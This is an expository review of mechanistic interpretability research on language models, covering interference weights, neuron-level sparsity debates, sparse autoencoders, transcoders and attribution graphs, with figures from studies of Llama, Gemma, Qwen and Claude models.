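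Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. The researchers computed effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens. For helpfulness, they relied on samples and worked examples, because calculating it takes a lot of compute outside the families that lead directly to logits.

### What the two scores pick out

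The weight from `IN` to `utions` is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from `IN`. Those lead to `T`, then `E`, then other plausible endings in capitals.

Large virtual weights sometimes do identify the connections that matter. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights already lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, so sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also interprets features of Gemma-2-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights, from their weights alone, and confirms the predicted effects by ablation. Its examples first had to pass three tests on their weights, so they don't show that a typical feature can be interpreted this way.

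Ranking weights by effectiveness doesn't remove all the interference either. Another feature in the one-layer model responds to the ends of French and other European words, yet its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script. The ranking moves these weights down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

A third feature is active on newlines in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive virtual weights come from position embeddings, yet a token's position barely changes the feature's input. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Attention to earlier code raises the input on newlines and other whitespace alike, but large negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature inactive on them. The weight from the newline token itself is small. Turner and colleagues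 had to add up several paths on real text to find this, because no single weight shows it.

They sampled 1,111 weights from across the model, covering the full range of effectiveness. The least effective had almost no effect on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. This makes sense because training strongly corrects harmful weights that change the output a lot, but hardly corrects those that barely change it.

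### The model is still dense

If interference were the main obstacle, removing it should leave few enough connections for a person to read. Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Number left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
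| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Deleting the smallest virtual weights first did far more damage for the same number removed. Even so, 50 million virtual weights is 17 times the number of weights in the original transformer. Keeping only 1 percent of all the virtual weights, which is close to the original number, made predictions much worse.

The researchers then asked whether a better score could do much more. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7 percent had no effect. Some of the positive averages could be due to chance, but tens of percent remained after the researchers excluded the averages they couldn't distinguish from zero. A description that keeps every helpful weight would still have tens of millions of them.

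However, most of the helpful weights contribute very little. The researchers estimate that 2.43 percent of all virtual weights (about 8 million) would keep 90 percent of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6 percent (about 45 million) would keep 99 percent. The length of the description therefore depends heavily on how much of the model's performance it has to explain, but even the shorter description has almost three times as many weights as the original model.

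These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time. In an analysis of the 2025 toy model, Arora and colleagues object that weights can interact when we remove many together. They learned a ranking by ablating weights jointly, and removing weights in that order brought the toy model's loss below that of the intact network. A learned ranking might prune the language model further than effectiveness did, although Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring method will do much better in this basis.

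The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. It would probably not have removed them all, because Olah and colleagues found interference weights even in toy models they had trained to convergence.

Even a successful pruning would describe the model only on text like that used to score the weights. Interference weights are real connections, so they can affect the output when an unusual input activates features that almost never occur together in training. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think alignment work can probably ignore interference weights, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

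### A better basis, or no short description

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis" and attribute this to the basis. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, 1,000 others begin them, and each word-ending token slightly raises the logits of every word-beginning token. Connecting the tokens directly takes a million virtual weights, and every one may be helpful. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,001 connections. The 47.6 percent could therefore contain a much smaller number of regularities, each counted many times. The transcoder also has some polysemantic features, and the four attention heads probably have several roles each.

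*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) makes this idea an explicit assumption, the "Virtual Sparse Weight Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a dense weight matrix factors without loss into separate operators for individual features in a larger, virtual space. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives theoretical support for the possibility by describing conditions under which many small circuits can share one network's weights, including that few are active at once and that inactive ones tolerate some noise. Trained language models may not meet these conditions.

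The alternative is that the model's predictions depend on an enormous number of weak regularities that no choice of units reduces to a short list. The loss rewards every regularity that improves prediction, however slightly. The effectiveness scores are consistent with this, since they form a continuum over many orders of magnitude, with no gap between weights that matter and weights that don't. An explanation of the model's output on a single prompt could still be short, because most sources are inactive and contribute nothing. Per-prompt attribution graphs rely on this, and they were originally developed to avoid interference weights. But short explanations of individual prompts might not combine into a short description of the whole model.

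The experiment doesn't settle which view is right, because failure in one basis doesn't rule out success in another. Success would be easier to recognize, and Turner and colleagues suggest looking for a basis in which we can discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful. Any measure of sparsity also needs to include the complexity of the units, or we could make any model sparse by hiding its computation inside them. As Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) remark in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one could otherwise call the entire model a single component and declare the work done. Their method, which splits the weight matrices into simple pieces, assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. They acknowledge that a network without this property couldn't be decomposed into separate functional units.

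Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on interference weights, has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely. Lindsey (2026) attributes the change largely to the need for methods that help with safety work now (*Interpretability team priorities update*), so the change is only weak evidence that no sparse description exists. Other groups are still looking for one. Gao and colleagues train networks with few connections from the start, while Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons of a dense model are already suitable units.

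## Whether dense models are already sparse in their own neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that the neurons of ordinary dense models are good units of explanation after all, with no need for a new basis or a new way of training. The dispute that followed involves three different claims:

- Few neurons matter on any one input.
- Each neuron has a short description.
- Few connections between neurons matter.

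Tracing an answer through a network requires all three. A short list of neurons explains little if nobody knows what they respond to, and a neuron with a clear meaning may still take input from thousands of others.

### Two hundred neurons for a choice between "is" and "are"

Many researchers believed that circuits made of neurons had to be large. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier work that compared sparse autoencoders with the outputs of MLP layers instead of the neurons' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open Meta model they studied, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, which together produce an output of 4,096 numbers that is added to the residual stream. Of the two, only the activations form a privileged basis, where features tend to align with single units.

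The researchers tested subject-verb agreement, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Some of the four sentence patterns put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each pattern, the researchers ranked the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values, and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output numbers.

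Circuit size also depended on how the neurons were ranked. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The network was the same both times, so part of its apparent density came from poor rankings, because of which researchers kept neurons they didn't need. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of neuron activations were again about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

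Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and the researchers count each one separately at every token position, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the total. But the score is a logit difference, so a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally doesn't change it, and such a neuron still contributes its average when it is left out of the circuit. The attention heads weren't candidates for removal, so they keep running too. The 200 neurons therefore carry the information about singular and plural, but much of the rest of the model still runs during the test.

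The circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas is about the same size. For that single prompt, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold, after the researchers excluded 12 by hand. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. These effects fit the labels well, but the six groups leave out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

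The size of such circuits also depends on the task. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* finds that the number of neurons that respond to a particular type of fact varies from one type to another. The result also depends on which internal signal the researcher uses to find the neurons.

### How many neurons a whole prediction needs

Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a broader test in November 2026. Tigges and colleagues measured how well Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predicts text in general, not how it chooses between two words. The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

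The selected experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent. For comparison, GPT-2 small's loss is 21 percent higher than that of GPT-2 XL, which has 12 times as many weights.

Later that month, the group inneratom-ai (2026) posted the most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, on the forum LessWrong. It points out that Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. If we count its neurons, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. (This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons and that roughly 820 out of 4,600 stay on in each layer.) If all the neurons are ranked together, some of the shared expert's weaker neurons can be removed too, and keeping 12 percent is enough to hold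 the rise in loss at 2.9 percent.

The group then applied the same limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, 17 of them dense. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token.

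| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share shows how selective a model's neurons are, and by that measure larger models are sparser. But the number of neurons is what matters for explaining a prediction, because a person can't read through a list of 286,000.

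These counts are probably higher than necessary. The method behind them ranks neurons by how strongly they activate, but a weakly active neuron with large outgoing weights can matter more than a strongly active one with small weights. It also sets the remaining neurons to zero, which Li and Janson found to be much more damaging than replacing them with the best constant, although on a different task and model. A better ranking and a less damaging replacement could lower the counts a great deal, and might change how they grow with size.

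The figures of 200 and 286,000 can both be right because they measure different things. Most of what a model computes at a token, such as the topic, the language and the likely parts of speech, is the same for "The parent" and "The parents". Arora and colleagues' test leaves out this shared computation, while the loss depends on all of it. Few neurons therefore matter for a narrow contrast between two similar prompts. For whole predictions in large dense models, the evidence supports only the claim that a small share of the neurons matters, which can still be a large number.

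Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but inneratom-ai found that this holds only on the tokens the router sends to them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

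### The classic polysemantic cases

These counts don't measure what a neuron responds to. The belief that most neurons have no short description comes largely from image classifiers, where one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the common explanation.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination. If so, the circuit gives no evidence of storage, and he regards it as ordinary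 generalization and composition. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

InceptionV1's last layer was another standard example, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He kept the network's size and training data the same, retrained it with standard improvements to the architecture, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

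He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together when space is short, neurons in the small versions should respond to the most arbitrary mixes of things. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is the most informative result in the essay because the two explanations predict different outcomes. But it comes from one family of image models, and a language model has to represent far more things.

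*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, less completely and clearly than principal components do. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so the finding is compatible with Cammarata's view that early architectures were the problem.

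Some neurons still seem to respond to several unrelated patterns. To explain them, Cammarata proposes a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

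Such a neuron's activation is still ambiguous. But if Cammarata is right, knowing one of the neuron's uses helps us guess where to look for the others. This wouldn't work if the uses were packed together arbitrarily. However, we can find some link between almost any two things after seeing them together, so the links we see may not be real. A useful test would be whether a judge who sees two uses can tell if they come from the same neuron or from different ones.

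### Ninety percent with one main job

In many recent models, including Qwen and Llama, an MLP neuron multiplies two signals. One is a gate that is close to zero most of the time. The other can be positive or negative, so when the gate is large, the neuron can activate strongly with either sign. The sign determines whether the neuron pushes the residual stream along its outgoing weights or in the opposite direction. Researchers therefore often describe the two signs separately, as the neuron's two poles.

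In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He contrasts this with two 2023 projects. An OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

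Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool used only the preceding text, so it listed some jobs for this neuron as unrelated when the next word was "boat". He calls the essay a working hypothesis. The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure. The group's counts don't contradict that figure, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have one job.

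### What a description can predict

A label that sounds right may still fail to predict when a neuron fires, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions could predict firing. To see how the model uses each neuron, they first traced which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons responded to it. They then grouped firings with similar circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Other neurons had several modes, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

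AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three main ways:

- Detection: a judge model that had only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these predictions recovered 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
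- Synthesis: a model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these tests because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to, so even a vague description can pass. Text on closely related topics would be a harder comparison. Synthesis shows that a description names something that drives the neuron, but not that nothing else does. An agent that knew only about Colorado could pass without discovering the neuron's response to tornadoes. Simulation provides the best evidence of the three that descriptions capture what the rest of the network uses, because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron fires as well as when.

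The results apply mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect at the extremes, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are also most precise there. Describing only these activations still leaves out some of the model's behaviour. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examines several language models and finds that even the neurons most relevant to a given concept consistently respond to other concepts. Each concept tends to produce activations in its own range, with little overlap. If this pattern is common, descriptions of the strongest activations miss some concepts, as they would for the toy-model neurons with secondary features.

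Some neurons in the circuits of Arora and colleagues also have puzzling descriptions. One neuron in layer 19 was among the largest contributors to subject-verb agreement after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". An automatic description links its negative activations to French verb forms such as "pourrait" ("could") and "va" ("goes"), which are singular and so fit the task. Its positive activations are supposedly linked to chemical production processes. Either the positive activations have an unrelated function or the description misses what their examples have in common, and the neuron's importance for grammar doesn't settle which.

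The choice of text is a more general concern. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability matters most for behaviour nobody expected, so explanations need testing on unusual inputs. The post lists five kinds it would like to see:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish
- glitch tokens, which are rare strings that make models behave strangely
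- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize late in training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

It also suggests comparing an explanation with what we could predict from the prompt alone. By this standard, a neuron labelled "Colorado" that fires on text about Colorado adds little unless we also learn how the model uses it. These points don't refute Goodfire's results, but they limit them to text like the text Goodfire used, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would care most about other text.

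### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons contribute to the output, whereas most descriptions of neurons start from the text that makes them fire. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have almost nothing in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name John.

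To read a neuron's output, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement behind this tool. We nudge the residual stream at a given layer, record how the final layer's vector changes, and average the result over many positions and prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights w by J and then by the unembedding matrix,

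W_U J w

tells us which tokens the neuron typically makes more or less likely. Without J, this would be only the neuron's direct contribution. Since J is an average, it can miss effects that depend on the particular prompt.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. These findings make polysemanticity less of an obstacle, because a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs is still easy to interpret if it always raises the logit of the same token, such as "John". We would still have to look at other neurons to tell whether the prompt was about software or scripture.

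Shone and Dunlap report that making the model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. Someone trying to find which part of the model produced an answer would therefore get a list of related contributions, often with no single responsible neuron. Redundancy still complicates ablation even when each neuron has a clear meaning.

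Even so, neurons have practical uses. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add when they fire. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results give little evidence about how complete a neuron-level explanation would be, because a neuron can be useful without accounting for everything the model does.

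### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

If neurons are this readable, the question is what happened to superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that it occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained networks that are at or near full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need for compression anywhere. She gives four reasons:

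1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
4. Goodfire's method for splitting up weight matrices, from Braun and colleagues, found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons.

GPT-2 small illustrates the second reason, since it has 48 MLP neurons for every dimension of its residual stream. The fourth reason is direct evidence, but it depends on the method finding all the pieces, because a decomposition that merged some of them would also give a low count.

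In some toy models, such as the one Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, neurons seemed to compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* casts doubt on a later example, a network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and disappeared when the mixing was removed. This removes one piece of evidence for superposition in neurons, but doesn't affect the earlier experiment.

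An obvious objection to Linsefors is that language models appear to know more facts than they have neurons. One possible answer, suggested by Shone and Dunlap's results, is that each fact uses several neurons and each neuron serves several related facts. A thousand neurons form about 166 million groups of three, so there are far more combinations than neurons. Whether this counts as superposition depends on what we call a feature. If every fact is a feature, there are more features than neurons, so the neurons are in superposition. They may not be if the features are the broader concepts that the facts share. Linsefors herself doesn't find superposition a very useful concept in practice.

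### Readable neurons, dense connections

If Linsefors is right, neurons could be easy to interpret while the connections between them remain hard to interpret, because every connection between MLP layers runs through the crowded residual stream. Turner and colleagues found this kind of problem in their one-layer model.

The tests by Goodfire and inneratom-ai don't show whether the connections between neurons are also sparse, because they silence neurons but leave every connection among the remaining ones in place. Keeping 21.5 percent of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model leaves only about 5 percent of the possible pairs, but those 286,000 neurons still form about 40 billion pairs. Goodfire's work on modes gives some reason for optimism, since a neuron's firings would be hard to group by circuit if no connections stood out. But it examines the surroundings of only one neuron at a time,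 and a full explanation has to link many neurons.

To test connections directly, Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons for subject-verb agreement, scored the connections between them and removed the weakest. With the best scoring method, they had to keep about 100,000 connections, an average of 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. On the same task, 200 neurons had been enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when all their connections stayed in place.

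## Kinds of sparsity, and sparse descriptions of dense models

The subject-verb circuits in Llama 3.1 8B had few neurons but many connections. Interpretability papers use "sparse" to mean having few neurons, having few connections, or several other things. They usually measure sparsity by L0, the number of nonzero entries in a list. The list (0, 3, 0, −0.2) has an L0 of 2, and replacing −0.2 with −0.0001 wouldn't change that, because L0 counts all nonzero entries equally.

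### What can be sparse

| Kind of sparsity | What L0 counts | Same for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | units active at a token | no |
| Weights | nonzero weights | yes |
| Attention links | earlier tokens a head takes information from | usually not |
| Experts | experts that process a token | no |
| Components used | components the output depends on | no |

None of these kinds of sparsity implies another. Consider a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, which has a million weights. If 1 percent of the neurons are active on a prompt, we have only 10 activations to explain, but each active neuron still has 1,000 incoming weights, or 10,000 in total. The next prompt may activate 10 different neurons, so understanding the layer on all text still involves all million weights. If instead 99 percent of the weights are zero, all 1,000 neurons may be active at once, but each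 has only 10 incoming connections on average. The layer then has 10,000 connections in total, and they are the same for every prompt.

Sparse attention links have a similar limit. If a head in GPT-2 small took information from only three earlier tokens, we would know where its information came from, but the head would still multiply each token's 768 numbers by a dense value matrix of 49,152 weights. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts on each token, but the weights within each expert are dense. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in Goodfire's test, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights on each token, and every neuron in a selected expert connects to every dimension of the residual stream.

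The last row of the table differs from the first because a component can be active without affecting the choice being explained. For example, a neuron can raise the logits of both quotation marks equally.

### Two early warnings

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Jonathan Frankle and David Bau, 2019) found that deleting unneeded weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, didn't make its units easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau counted the units that responded to a concept people would recognize. The number stayed about the same until they had removed more than 90 percent of the weights, by which point accuracy had begun to suffer.

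The second warning comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), another paper by Elhage and colleagues. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in MLP layers with one that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) give about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (4, 4, 0, 0) give about (2, 2, 0, 0). A feature with its own neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, while a feature spread over two neurons loses half. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35 to 60 percent. But the models performed worse until the researchers added a layer normalization after the new nonlinearity. Normalization rescales the whole output, so a pattern of many small activations can come out as strong as a single large one. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the change had made some features easier to find and others harder, because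 some were probably still in superposition, hidden in the small activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most researchers since then have left the model dense and fitted a sparser description to it. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The survey by Barez and colleagues sets out the standard version:

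1. Choose a location in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 10, and record its activation vector h on a large amount of text.
2. Compute a longer list of numbers, z = σ(W_in h + b), where σ is a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. The list often has 4 to 32 times as many entries as h.
3. Reconstruct h as Dz. Each column of D is a direction, and z gives the strength of each.
4. Train W_in, b and D to minimize ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z.

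The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes activity. Researchers call the entries of z features, although they aren't guaranteed to match the features the model uses. The penalty uses the sum of the entries' sizes instead of L0 because L0 doesn't change when an entry changes slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of each column of D, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser.

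This penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose a single feature is present with strength 1. The loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder's value for the feature is 0.9. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage. Top-k autoencoders keep the k largest entries, commonly between 32 and 150, and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and leave any value above it unchanged.

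The reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. According to Braun and colleagues, replacing that layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions made the model predict only as well as it had after 10 percent of its pretraining compute.

The sparsity penalty can also distort the features. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short". But if the "short" feature's direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction, the autoencoder can represent the word with one active feature instead of two. The general feature then does not activate on a word it should detect. Barez and colleagues call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, a broad feature breaks up into narrower ones as the autoencoder gets larger. Barez and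 colleagues also report that up to half of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder rarely or never activate.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes which features are present at one location in a model, but not how the model computed them. To trace a feature through the next MLP layer, we would have to follow it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the resulting connection would differ for every input.

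In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP layer instead. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP layer's input and predicts its output:

h_out ≈ W_out z + b_out, with z = σ(W_in h_in + b_in)

A transcoder is a wider MLP layer with few active units. With transcoders, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times the virtual weight between them, so only the activation depends on the input. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

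Using a separate transcoder for each layer can still give long and repetitive explanations. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the explanation for the prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:` contained a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next.

Their cross-layer transcoder merges such chains. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is therefore a sum over features from all layers up to ℓ:

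ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) D_(k→ℓ) a_k

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k, and D_(k→ℓ) contains their directions for layer ℓ. In the Copenhagen example, the seven features became features in the first layer only.

All these extra matrices make the description large. With L layers, a stream of d dimensions and e·d features per layer, Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

e d² (L² + 3L) / 2

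For a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small and e = 32, this is 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the model itself has. Training one for Gemma-2-9B takes an estimated 3,844 hours on an H100 data-centre processor.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest versions had these results:

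| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

These errors accumulate when the transcoder replaces every MLP layer at once. After this replacement, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

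Cross-layer transcoders clearly outperformed the model's own neurons in this study, but the neuron baseline selected neurons only by whether their activation exceeded a threshold. When Arora and colleagues later ranked neurons by a better estimate of their effect, neuron circuits became as small as autoencoder circuits, so the 2025 comparison probably understates what neurons can do.

### Attribution graphs

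A model that gives the same top token half of the time is a poor substitute for the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they want to explain:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention fractions and normalization divisors. Hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The activations and the output now match the original exactly.
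3. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature on every later one, as the source's activation times the virtual weight between them. With attention and normalization fixed, these effects add up to the later feature's total input.
4. Delete the features and connections with the least influence on the answer.
5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

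The first five steps produce an attribution graph. For the prompt `The National Digital Analytics Group (N`, which the model completes with `DAG`, the graph has three main paths. They begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote the first letter of each word, and end at the logit for `DAG`.

The deletion in step 4 matters because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. With the default settings, deletion removes about nine tenths of the features and reduces the explained share of the computation by about 20 percent. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms. For another acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27.

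The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so it is less impressive than it sounds. They are also unexplained themselves. Ameisen and colleagues describe Claude refusing a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training data, so this is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to investigate unusual inputs.

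The other large gap is that the graph doesn't show why heads attend to particular words, because step 1 fixed the attention fractions. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because induction heads attend to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

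Kamath and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which attributes attention scores to pairs of features. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that making the model's attention sparse first makes this part of the analysis much simpler too.

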